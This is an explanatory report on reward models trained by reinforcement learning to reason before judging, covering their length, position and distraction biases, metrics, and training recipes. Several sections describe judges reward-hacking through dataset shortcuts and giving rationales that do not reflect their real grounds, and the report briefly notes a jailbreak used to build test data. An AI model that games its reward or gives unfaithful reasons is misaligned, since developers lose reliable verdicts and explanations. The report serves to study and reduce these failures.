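# How reward models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before judging perform on bias tests

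## Reward models, their biases and how bias is measured

A reward model scores or ranks another model's answers. Developers of large language models use reward models in place of human judges because training requires far more verdicts than people can supply. In 2025 several groups built reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They used reinforcement learning to train that reasoning on pairs of answers where they already knew which was better. The main early examples are DeepSeek-GRM (from the Chinese company DeepSeek), J1 (from Meta), RM-R1 and JudgeLRM. Their developers report that reasoning makes these models less likely to be swayed by the length, formatting or order of the answers, but the results depend a good deal on what each test measures and who ran it.

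### What a reward model does

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on human comparisons and then use its scores to train the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists two other uses, picking the best of several candidate answers when a model is in use and filtering machine-written examples before they enter a training set. A bias in the reward model can affect all three uses. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, the language model in training learns to write long answers.

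Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, illustrate such quirks with a simple example. A prompt asks which number is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. A short answer correctly states that 0.9 is larger, while a padded answer opens with "After detailed examination of the decimal values" and wrongly concludes that 0.11 is larger.

A scalar reward model reads the prompt with one answer and outputs one number, with no text. Developers commonly train it with the Bradley–Terry objective, which penalises the model by

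$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{padded}})$$

where each *r* is a score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the short answer gets 2.0 and the padded one 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% probability that the short answer is better, and the penalty is 0.20. With the scores the other way round it is 1.70. Only the difference counts, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

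A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, and a program reads a score or verdict from that text. The model might note that 0.9 equals 0.90, compare 90 hundredths with 11, and choose the short answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepSeek-GRM, also describes a semi-scalar type, which writes a critique and outputs a number beside it. A scalar model returns the same number every time it scores the same input, whereas a generative model can produce several different judgements of one pair, which the user can pool by voting. A reasoning reward model is a generative reward model trained to reason at length before giving its verdict. In this report, that training uses reinforcement learning unless stated otherwise.

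Models also differ in how many answers they judge at once. A pairwise judge reads two answers together and picks the better one, while a pointwise judge gives each answer its own score. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds in *J1*. Their pointwise J1 reads a single answer and rates it from 0 to 10, so order cannot affect the score, but two answers can tie. DeepSeek-GRM is pointwise in a looser sense. It gives every answer a score from 1 to 10 but may read several answers at once. Order could therefore still matter, so Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each sample.

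### Length, position and distraction

Length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer answer regardless of its quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language models as judges, called it verbosity bias and tested for it by comparing 23 answers that contained a numbered list with versions lengthened by repetition. GPT-4 preferred the longer version much less often than the other judges did.

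Judges can also favour shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), when the test expanded one answer in a pair, three judges leaned towards the longer answer, a Claude model leaned slightly towards the shorter, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. Choosing the longer answer does not prove bias, because that answer may be more complete. When the test instead cut one answer short, every judge mostly chose the longer, more complete one, with accuracy between 88% and 100%.

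This is why measurements of length bias can look contradictory. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges they tested. But they used existing answers, in which length and quality vary together in unknown ways. A near-zero correlation there is weak evidence of how a judge treats deliberate padding, and Norman and colleagues warn against taking their result to mean that the problem is solved.

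Position bias is a tendency for the verdict to depend on which answer comes first. Most of the judges in the 2023 study favoured the first answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 tended to favour the last answer on datasets of human preferences. A test that measures only favouritism toward the first answer would miss this bias.

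Distraction bias is the tendency of irrelevant material in an answer or prompt to change the verdict. Tests for it often use deliberately silly sentences. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which introduced a set of bias tests called CALM, inserted the statement "Assistant A loves eating pasta" into the judge's instructions. Wang and colleagues show a case in which the sentence "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" led a reasoning model to write about the hike instead of the question and reach the wrong answer.

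### Bias and error

A judge may also choose the padded answer by mistaking 0.11 for a larger number than 0.9, because 11 is larger than 9. This judge is in error because it lacks the knowledge or the reasoning to see which answer is right. It still picks the wrong answer when the order is swapped and the padding and all other distractions are removed. A biased judge, by contrast, can get the bare comparison right and still change its verdict when something irrelevant changes.

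Zhou and colleagues put the distinction formally. Let *J* be the judge, *I* the instruction, *R* the set of answers and *C* the context of the judgement, meaning whatever surrounds the answers. Let $Q(I, R_i)$ stand for the qualities of answer *i* that bear on the task. The verdict should then depend on those qualities and on nothing else:

$$J(I, R, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\})$$

In practice each answer also has irrelevant attributes $Z_i$, such as tone, length or formatting, and the verdict may respond to these and to the context:

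$$J(I, R, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\}, \{Z_i\}, C)$$

Bias is a systematic shift in the verdict when *Z* or *C* changes and every *Q* stays fixed, whereas error is a bad estimate of *Q*. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier test sets for mixing the two. One of their examples is an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that accepts this answer has made an arithmetic error, but CALM classifies it as "fallacy-oversight bias".

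A bias test based on this definition changes one irrelevant feature of an answer while holding its quality fixed, then checks whether the verdict changes. Holding quality fixed is the hard part, because making an answer longer or more confident can also change its quality.

In real judges, errors and bias interact. Wang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 abandoning a correct first judgement on a chemistry question after reading a false citation, and suggest that such models defer to authority when they are uncertain of the facts. If so, a judge with better knowledge will look less biased because it is uncertain less often, though it may be just as biased when it is uncertain. Training rewards reasoning reward models for correct verdicts, so a better score on a bias test could come from fewer errors, weaker bias, or both.

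### Accuracy in one order and in both

Most published scores for reward models are accuracies on labelled pairs. *RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. PPE (Frick and colleagues) contains 16,038 human preference pairs from the voting site Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers labelled for correctness. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 18,000 preference pairs from 49 real-world scenarios covering helpfulness and harmlessness. It tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers and the best of several.

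On any such set, single-order accuracy is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the right answer when it sees each pair once. Position-consistent accuracy is the share on which it picks the right answer in both orders. The flip rate is the share on which it picks a different answer when the order is swapped. Replying "the first one" both times counts as a flip, because the swap puts a different answer first.

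Accuracy measured with each pair of answers shown in only one order means little unless the position of the correct answer is random. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) points out that CALM's data always shows the better answer first, so a judge biased towards the first answer looks accurate. Norman and colleagues report that RewardBench also lists every correct answer first, and they randomised the order before testing on it. Without randomisation, a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%.

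When the answers are placed in random order, the same judge scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. The table shows what four hypothetical judges would score if they always named a winner. The last two pick the right answer in both orders on 40% of pairs and differ only in how they judge the rest.

| Judge | Single-order accuracy | Position-consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | 100% |
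| Tosses a fresh coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Right on 40% of pairs, picks the first answer on the rest | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Right on 40% of pairs, tosses a coin on the rest | 70% | 55% | 30% |

The coin gets 25% because it must be right twice, with a 50% chance each time. A pair whose verdict flips is judged correctly in exactly one of the two orders, so position-consistent accuracy equals the average accuracy over both orders minus half the flip rate. The last two judges score the same in a single order but 15 points apart when the answers are also tested in the swapped order. If the third judge could identify the better answer in 60% of pairs instead of 40%, its flip rate would fall from 60% to 40%, even though it would still pick the first answer in all the other pairs.

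Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they later trained into the smaller J1 judge, on the correctness part of PPE. It scored 54.7% with the two responses in one order and 54.1% with them reversed, but it was right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Their headline results use single-order accuracy for PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, but position-consistent accuracy, which requires a correct verdict in both orders, for JudgeBench. A lower score on JudgeBench may therefore come from the stricter metric as much as from harder questions. Their column for flipped verdicts is not a pure measure of order effects either, because it counts ties for pointwise judges.

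Frick and colleagues include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, judges answers by length alone. It averages 46% on the correctness part of PPE and only 31% on the coding problems there, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A preference for longer answers lowers accuracy on a test like this, but would raise it on one where the better answers happen to be longer.

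Flip rate also differs from position bias, which Norman and colleagues measure as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts, across both orders, that favour the first slot. A judge that decides by coin toss will, on average, change its verdict on half of all pairs when the order is swapped, but its position bias will be zero because the changes cancel out. A high flip rate may therefore reflect random choices, a consistent preference for one slot, or both.

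Repeating a test with the answers in the same order can show whether a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, but it cannot reveal a consistent position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer would give the same verdict every time. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had near-perfect test–retest reliability (0.992) but also the largest position bias of the 21 judges (0.192).

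### Accuracy before and after a cue

To measure distraction and similar biases, researchers run the judge twice, once on the clean pair and once with a cue added, and compare the results. Wang and colleagues report accuracy before and after the cue is added, and a robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Zhou and colleagues, whose formula appears above, use a bias sensitivity rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong with the cue.

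The three measures can give different results for the same judge. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 clean pairs right, and adding a cue turns 14 of those wrong and 5 of the other 30 right. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 61%, because the 5 corrections offset some of the 14 new errors. The robustness rate is 81% because 81 verdicts stay the same, but 25 of those were wrong both with and without the cue. The bias sensitivity rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%.

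Researchers can't use these numbers to distinguish a cue's effect from random variation unless they also rerun the clean pairs. Wang and colleagues sampled their judges at a temperature of 0.7, which lets replies vary from run to run, and averaged three runs. Even so, GPT-4o's accuracy on one of their datasets, before any cue was added, was 76%, 66%, 78% and 80% in four separate experiments. A shift of five points is therefore weak evidence of bias, but the 36-point fall they found for DeepSeek-R1 on the same dataset, after a false claim about majority opinion, is hard to attribute to chance.

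### Who did the measuring

Most figures for the new reward models come from their developers, who choose the benchmarks, the judging prompt and which version of the model to publish. Whitehouse and colleagues selected their J1 models by accuracy on RewardBench, which is also one of the five benchmarks they report. This practice is common and they disclose it, but it makes the RewardBench score the least independent of the five.

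Other figures appear as baselines in papers that promote a rival model. Authors have little reason to search for the prompt that best suits a competitor, so a strong result for the competitor is more informative than a weak one. Many of these baselines are also copied from earlier papers. Whitehouse and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM-27B at 64.7% on the human-preference part of PPE and 59.8% on the correctness part, and mark both figures as taken from earlier papers. The same figures appear in Liu and colleagues' own results for DeepSeek-GRM, so the two papers report a single group's measurements. A replication would require another group to run the model on the pairs again, which could expose a favourable answer order or a faulty rule for reading verdicts in the first run. In their own table, Liu and colleagues separate "reported" scores from those they reproduced.

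Tests by researchers with no judge of their own to promote are less subject to these pressures, but may not cover the models in question. Norman and colleagues, who had no judge to promote, collected about 541,000 judgements. But they tested 21 general-purpose models and switched off built-in reasoning in those that have it, so the results cannot show how reasoning affects bias. Wang and colleagues do compare reasoning models with closely related models that lack the extra training. They promote no judge in that study, but three of the names on it, Qian Wang, Nuo Chen and Bingsheng He, also appear on the JudgeLRM paper. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 existing judges and then trained debiased judges of their own, so their comparisons among other people's models deserve more trust than their comparisons with the models they built.

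## How reinforcement learning trains a judge to reason

Preference data records which of two answers is better but rarely includes the reasons. To teach a judge to reason by imitation, developers would need many good written judgements, and few exist. Reinforcement learning needs only the labels, because the judge writes its own reasoning and training strengthens whatever reasoning ended in the right verdict.

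### The shared training loop

A training step starts with a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better one. The judge writes several judgements, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. A short program extracts the verdict from each judgement and compares it with the label. In the simplest version, a correct verdict gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final verdict, not on the reasoning.

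DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, JudgeLRM and J1 all turn these rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled output with the others for the same prompt. An older method, PPO, relies on a separate estimate of how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. For a group of *G* judgements with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of judgement *i* is

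$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a judge writes seven judgements of one pair and five of them are correct. The mean reward is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each correct judgement has an advantage of about +0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. The algorithm makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the five correct judgements more likely and those in the two wrong ones less likely.

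A correct verdict gets a larger advantage when fewer of the seven verdicts are correct. If only one were correct, its advantage would be about +2.45. If all seven were correct, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. This is a good reason to remove easy pairs, and Liu and colleagues dropped from DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning data every example that a smaller model judged correctly in all three attempts.

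Only the differences between rewards relative to their spread matter, so rewards of 1 and 0 give exactly the same advantages as +1 and −1. J1 uses 1 and 0, and Whitehouse and colleagues also tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. With that penalty, the 8B model gained 2.9 points on JudgeBench and lost 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, a test of 205 pairs with detailed instructions. If their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual, the two schemes should train nearly the same judge, and the differences probably reflect how much scores vary from one training run to the next.

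GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm maximises

$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

averaged over tokens and judgements, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the judge's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference copy. RM-R1 sets ε to 0.2, so there is nothing more to gain from a token in a correct judgement once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.

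Liu and colleagues tried four values of the penalty coefficient β and found the largest, 0.08, the most stable. When β was too small, DeepSeek-GRM tended to collapse on some categories of test, such as chat questions in RewardBench, and to favour others. They describe their model as free of "severe biases", by which they mean this unevenness across categories, not biases related to length or answer order.

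GRPO gives every token in a judgement the same advantage, so it cannot credit the sentence that settled the question more than an irrelevant sentence next to it.

### Recipes that begin with written judgements

DeepSeek-GRM and the main RM-R1 models learn to imitate written judgements before reinforcement learning starts.

Liu and colleagues based their training method on criteria, which they call principles. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4o wrote principles for each question, and the researchers kept only those that had led to correct scores. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the open model Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so some of the filtered principles' advantage over the self-written ones may come from information about those answers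 rather than from better criteria. Still, the result led the researchers to treat writing principles as a skill to train.

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, trains the model to write principles, a critique and scores from 1 to 10 as one piece of text. In one of their examples, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM weights the depth of the analogies and coverage at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. It then discusses both answers and scores them 8 and 9, so its preference matches the label. A scalar reward model that they trained for comparison preferred the other answer.

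The first training stage, rejective fine-tuning, teaches this format. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes three judgements of each training item. Liu and colleagues discard judgements that don't score the labelled best answer highest, and drop an item as too easy if all three judgements are right. If the model gets an item wrong every time, they can add the correct answer to the prompt, which they call hinted sampling. The new judge then learns to imitate about 186,000 remaining judgements, mixed with 1.07 million examples of general instructions.

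The second stage runs the GRPO loop on 237,000 training items, with a group of four judgements for each. The reward is +1 if the labelled best answer gets the highest score outright and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. A few items contain a single answer to a question with a checkable solution. For these, the score must match a label of 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues give no reward for correct formatting and rely on the strong KL penalty to preserve it.

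Reinforcement learning itself adds only 1.1 points to the model's average score over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE, raising it from 68.8% after fine-tuning to 69.9%. The gain is larger when the fine-tuning data contains no judgements, with the score rising from 66.1% to 68.7%. Training without principles lowers the final score from 69.9% to 67.5%, a bigger change than the 1.1 points gained from reinforcement learning.

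Once trained, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times and add up the scores. Three samples of (8, 8), (7, 9) and (8, 9) would total 23 for the first answer and 26 for the second, a wider gap than in any one sample. Liu and colleagues also trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that reads a judgement and estimates whether its verdict is correct. Only scores from the half of the judgements it rates highest are then added up. With 32 samples, adding up all the scores raises the average to 71.0%, and using the meta reward model to select them raises it to 72.8%.

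One of the paper's examples shows the kind of judgement this filter is meant to catch. The judge compares two JavaScript functions that compute a number sequence. The first adds a term that does not belong, and the second is correct. In one sampled judgement, the judge claims to find a mistake in both functions and gives each an 8. The meta reward model scores this judgement at −15.8. But the meta reward model was trained on the same kind of label as the judge, which records only whether the scores picked the right answer. It can therefore learn any feature of a judgement that tends to go with a correct verdict, not just sound reasoning.

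In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had stronger models write the first-stage examples, a process known as distillation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a judgement for each of about 8,700 pairs. Roughly a quarter were wrong, mostly on harder chat questions. For these pairs, OpenAI's o3 received the faulty reasoning and the correct answer and wrote a new version. In about 2,000 examples, therefore, o3 was justifying a verdict it had been given.

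RM-R1's prompt has the judge sort each task into one of two types, chat or reasoning. For a chat task, the judge writes a weighted rubric, justifies it, and compares the answers against it. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem and then checks both answers against its solution. Reinforcement learning then trains the judge on about 64,000 pairs, with seven judgements per pair and a reward of +1 or −1 for each judgement. A second set of RM-R1 models starts from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These models skip the distillation stage and use a simpler prompt.

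Chen, Li and colleagues tested each part of their training method on RewardBench with a 32B model. The untrained model scored 85.8%, and reinforcement learning alone raised that to 89.5%. Adding rubrics raised the score to 90.1%, sorting by task type to 90.8%, and distillation to 91.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, but on this benchmark it accounted for 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain. Distillation also made training steadier, and in a 14B model trained without it, the reward dropped sharply near the end.

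### Recipes that go straight to reinforcement learning

JudgeLRM and J1 skip the initial stage of training on written judgements. For *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on a public dataset of 100,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 had scored both answers. Their judge reasons first and then scores each answer from 1 to 10.

The reward is the sum of four parts. The format part is 1 if the reasoning and scores appear in the right tags and order, −0.5 if a score falls outside the allowed range, and −1 for severe formatting errors. The other three parts compare the judge's scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, with GPT-4's, $s_1^*$ and $s_2^*$. The relation part is 2 if both sets of scores favour the same answer or both show a tie, and −1.5 if they disagree.

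The absolute part depends on the total distance between the two sets of scores, $d = |s_1 - s_1^*| + |s_2 - s_2^*|$:

$$r_{\text{absolute}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d = 0 \\ 0.6 & \text{if the relation is correct and } d \le 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The confidence part adds 0.2 if the relation is correct and the judge's scores are at least as far apart as GPT-4's. The table shows the reward for a well-formatted judgement if GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 5.

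| Judge's scores | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The finer grading appears to help. When Chen, Hu and colleagues removed the absolute and confidence parts of the reward, the 7B judge's agreement with human labels on a separate test set, PandaLM, fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. They also tried adding 0.2 to the reward when the reasoning was longer than 120 tokens. Agreement did not change, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by almost four points.

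JudgeLRM's reward checks the reasoning only for correct tags. The prompt tells the judge to avoid "order, length, style or other bias", but the reward doesn't check whether the judge does so.

J1 starts from larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and uses much less data. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. About 17,000 pairs use prompts from WildChat, a collection of user requests to chatbots. A language model produced the worse answer in each of these pairs by writing a "noisy" variant of the request and answering that instead, so the answer addresses a slightly different question. The other 5,000 pairs use problems from MATH, a set of competition questions with known solutions, and the worse answer has the wrong result.

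J1's main reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues also trained J1 on both answer orders and tried a consistency reward and a pointwise version. A reward for correct formatting brought no clear improvement. During training, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers for correctness. RM-R1's prompt contains explicit instructions for similar steps, whereas J1's default prompt contains only an instruction to think before judging.

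*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the simplest recipe, a reward of +1 or −1, to train Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. To isolate the effect of reasoning, it compares them with the same base models trained on the same data to give a verdict without reasoning. Reasoning helped most where the judge could work out an answer and check it. At 32B, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 90.9% to 98.3% but lowered it on hard chat questions from 85.1% to 81.1%. The overall score rose only slightly, from 90.4% to 91.2%.

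### Base models, data and labels

These judges differ in nearly everything that could affect their scores.

| Judge | Base models | Data for reinforcement learning | Where the labels come from | Judgements imitated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Gemma-2-27B | 237,000 items | In-house and public preference sets; answer matching for MATH | 186,000 |
| RM-R1 | Qwen-2.5-Instruct, 7B to 32B | About 64,000 pairs | Public preference sets, including code with deliberate bugs | About 8,700 |
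| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B and 7B | 100,000 pairs | GPT-4 | None |
| J1 | Llama 8B and 70B | 22,000 pairs | The way each pair was constructed | None |
| Reward Reasoning Models | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B and 32B | About 420,000 pairs | Public preference sets, GPT-4o, rule-based answer checks | None |

The base model can explain much of the difference between two judges. On PPE as a whole, J1-70B scores 69.6% and DeepSeek-GRM-27B scores 62.2%, and Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the gap to their synthetic data. But J1-70B's base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, already scored 65.8%, so about half of the lead existed before they trained it. EvalPlanner-70B is a fairer comparison for testing the method, because this earlier judge was trained on the same 22,000 pairs without online reinforcement learning. It scores 67.9%, 1.7 points below J1-70B.

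The source of the labels affects bias more directly. Labels based on known solutions to mathematics problems are hard to dispute, but they cover only questions with such solutions. GPT-4 can label answers on any topic, but its labels reflect its own preferences. If GPT-4 overrated a long answer, JudgeLRM loses reward for rating it accurately. Labels for constructed pairs like J1's don't rely on anyone's preferences, but they are correct only if the answer to the altered request really is worse.

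### How correct verdicts can reinforce a bias

In the earlier group of seven judgements, five were correct. Two of those five might have checked the facts in both answers and found an error in one, while the other three picked the same answer because it "looks more detailed". All five have the same advantage, +0.63, so the update makes the judge more likely to write "looks more detailed" and base its verdict on that, just as it makes the judge more likely to check facts and rely on them.

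An outcome reward penalises a bias on pairs where the bias leads to the wrong answer, so its effect depends on how often that happens in the training data. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 60% of a set of hard pairs, and the judge cannot tell which answer is right. If the reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, guessing at random earns an average of 0, while always choosing the longer answer earns 0.2. Training will push the judge towards longer answers, even though they are wrong in 40% of the pairs. RM-R1's training data includes 8,504 pairs aimed at length bias, which should reduce the reward for this shortcut. Training data will not include pairs aimed at shortcuts that nobody thought of.

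Chen, Li and colleagues found one of these in a widely used public dataset, Skywork Reward Preference 80K. In one part of it, about 30% of the whole and mostly mathematics and code, the rejected answers consistently contained a marker that opens a new turn in a conversation, and the accepted answers did not. A judge could have scored almost perfectly on these pairs by looking for the marker, without doing any mathematics, and would have received the full outcome reward. Chen, Li and colleagues removed that part of the data. Liu and colleagues also used the dataset for DeepSeek-GRM. They describe relabelling part of another source, UltraFeedback, but do not mention this problem.

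Chen, Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning should nevertheless resist shortcuts better than imitation does. They compare a judge that follows a shortcut with one that follows a robust rule. The two rules disagree on a share ε of the imitation examples and a share δ of the cases seen during reinforcement learning. Imitation examples are filtered for quality, which tends to remove cases where the shortcut fails, so ε is smaller than δ. Giving up the shortcut lowers the imitation error by ε but raises the expected reward by δ. If ε were 1% and δ 10%, reinforcement learning would provide ten times the incentive to drop the shortcut.

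The proof holds, but it defines the correct label as the one the robust rule gives, so it doesn't cover biased labels. It also gives no protection against a shortcut that works on every training pair, because δ is then zero. The marker in the Skywork data was close to being such a shortcut.

An example from the same paper shows the kind of reasoning an outcome-trained judge may learn. Two answers list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, one naming eleven without explanation and the other explaining seven. A judge trained by reinforcement learning without distillation weighed relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, did not check any of the symptoms, and chose the bare list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the explained list, which matched the label. It criticised the bare list for including items such as "vision loss" that it considered not typical of the disease, but vision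 loss is a recognised complication because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. Chen, Li and colleagues present this as an example of good judgement, but part of the reason given for the correct verdict is doubtful, and this would not have changed the reward.

### Whether the stated reasons are sound

Liu and colleagues had the same problem when preparing their fine-tuning data. When the prompt contained the correct answer as a hint, the judgements sometimes "shortcut the generated critique", especially on reasoning tasks. A model that knows which answer should win can write a plausible critique without assessing the answers. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their comparison of training sets offers indirect evidence of its effect. Removing the hinted judgements lowered the fine-tuned model's average from 68.8% to 68.0%, while removing the unhinted ones instead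 lowered it to 67.4%. The hinted judgements therefore still helped, though Liu and colleagues suspect the shortcuts made them less valuable. The judgements that o3 rewrote for RM-R1 carry the same risk, since o3 also knew the answer.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) scores judges on "rationale consistency", meaning whether their reasons are right as well as their verdicts. Rationale consistency declined when training rewarded only the verdict, so a judge can get better at picking the winner while its explanations get worse. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment". The term usually implies hidden aims, but here it means only that the model predicts the right label for the wrong reasons. The judges in the study also differ widely in rationale consistency, even though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro do not stand out clearly from the others on accuracy.

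A judge can give sound reasons for a verdict that are not what led it to that verdict. For example, it might choose an answer for its length, then justify the choice by citing a real factual error in the other answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies this kind of rationalisation in judges of written summaries, reviews earlier experiments in which language models often relied on hidden cues to reach an answer and left them out of their reasoning. Reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them. If the same holds for reward models, reading a judge's reasoning is a poor way to find out whether it is biased, and it is more reliable to change the cue and see whether the verdict changes.

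*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the correctness of a model's verdicts, which developers rely on to teach it good analysis, is a noisy training signal. With two answers to choose from, a worthless critique followed by a guess earns full reward half the time. The paper also argues that generative models are less susceptible than scalar models to statistical regularities across the whole dataset, because they must analyse each pair explicitly. This is plausible for a judge that bases its verdict on its analysis, but less convincing for one that settles its verdict on other grounds first.

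### Rewards for the reasoning itself

The most direct remedy is to check the rationale as well as the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does this with GRPO, rewarding a judgement only when both are correct. In its simplest form, this rule would reward only two of the seven judgements in the group, the ones that checked the facts. Their advantage would rise from +0.63 to +1.58. The three that picked the right answer because it looked more detailed would drop from +0.63 to −0.63, the same as the judgements that picked the wrong answer. In the paper's experiments, this training raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%.

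*Judging the Justification* (2026), from the University of Connecticut, focuses on judgements that outcome rewards cannot tell apart. Its method, DeCert, assesses whether each rationale is valid and supports the verdict, without using a reference explanation. When several sampled judgements reach the same correct verdict, DeCert pairs a better-justified one with a worse-justified one and trains the judge to prefer the better. Position-consistent accuracy rose by up to 14.8 points, but this was the best result across two model families and several benchmarks, so the typical gain is smaller. Supervising the justification reduced answer-order bias, which suggests that some of the verdicts that changed with the order had little reasoning behind them.

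Other work uses human feedback to define good reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* proposes learning from people's written comments instead of their preferences alone. *EnGRICH* (2026) extends this idea to data without comments. It trains a model called MetaCritic on human critiques, then uses it to reward the reasoning in new judgements where only the preferred answer is known. The paper reports consistent improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks. However, a language model prepared the reference rubrics used to set up MetaCritic, and another, GPT-5.5, assessed the quality of the critiques, so a bias that these models share could go unnoticed.

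A judge can be rewarded for its reasoning even when that reasoning is unsound. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains judges without human labels. The method samples eight judgements of a pair and combines their average verdict with the labels it gave that pair in earlier rounds. It uses the result as the label for the current round, but skips the pair if the two signals cancel out. Judgements that agree with the label receive a reward of 1, and those that disagree receive -1. Agreeing judgements receive another 0.1 if their critiques are among the most similar in meaning to the rest of the group. If most of the critiques praise the level of detail, a judgement can therefore earn the bonus by doing the same.

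Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 70.9% to 72.2% after training on labels it had produced itself, almost as much as with ordinary GRPO on supplied labels (72.5%). With the bonus for similar critiques, training on its own labels raised the score to 73.5%. These results suggest that reinforcement learning works partly by making the judge give its most common verdict more often. This improves accuracy when that verdict is right, but when the verdict comes from a bias that most of the samples share, it makes the bias more consistent too.

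## Results on RM-Bench, where length and formatting vary

Training on correct verdicts can strengthen a preference for long or neatly formatted answers when those answers happen to win. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) created *RM-Bench* to test how much a reward model relies on that preference. They objected that earlier benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could pick the winner by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, both answers to a prompt usually come from the same model, and each appears in several styles.

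### How RM-Bench separates content from style

The dataset has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for mathematics and 228 for code. Each has a correct answer and a wrong one. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) to make the model add factual errors to it. Human annotators checked that the first answer was correct and the second contained errors. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem, checked them using known solutions and automated tests, and kept one correct answer and one wrong one.

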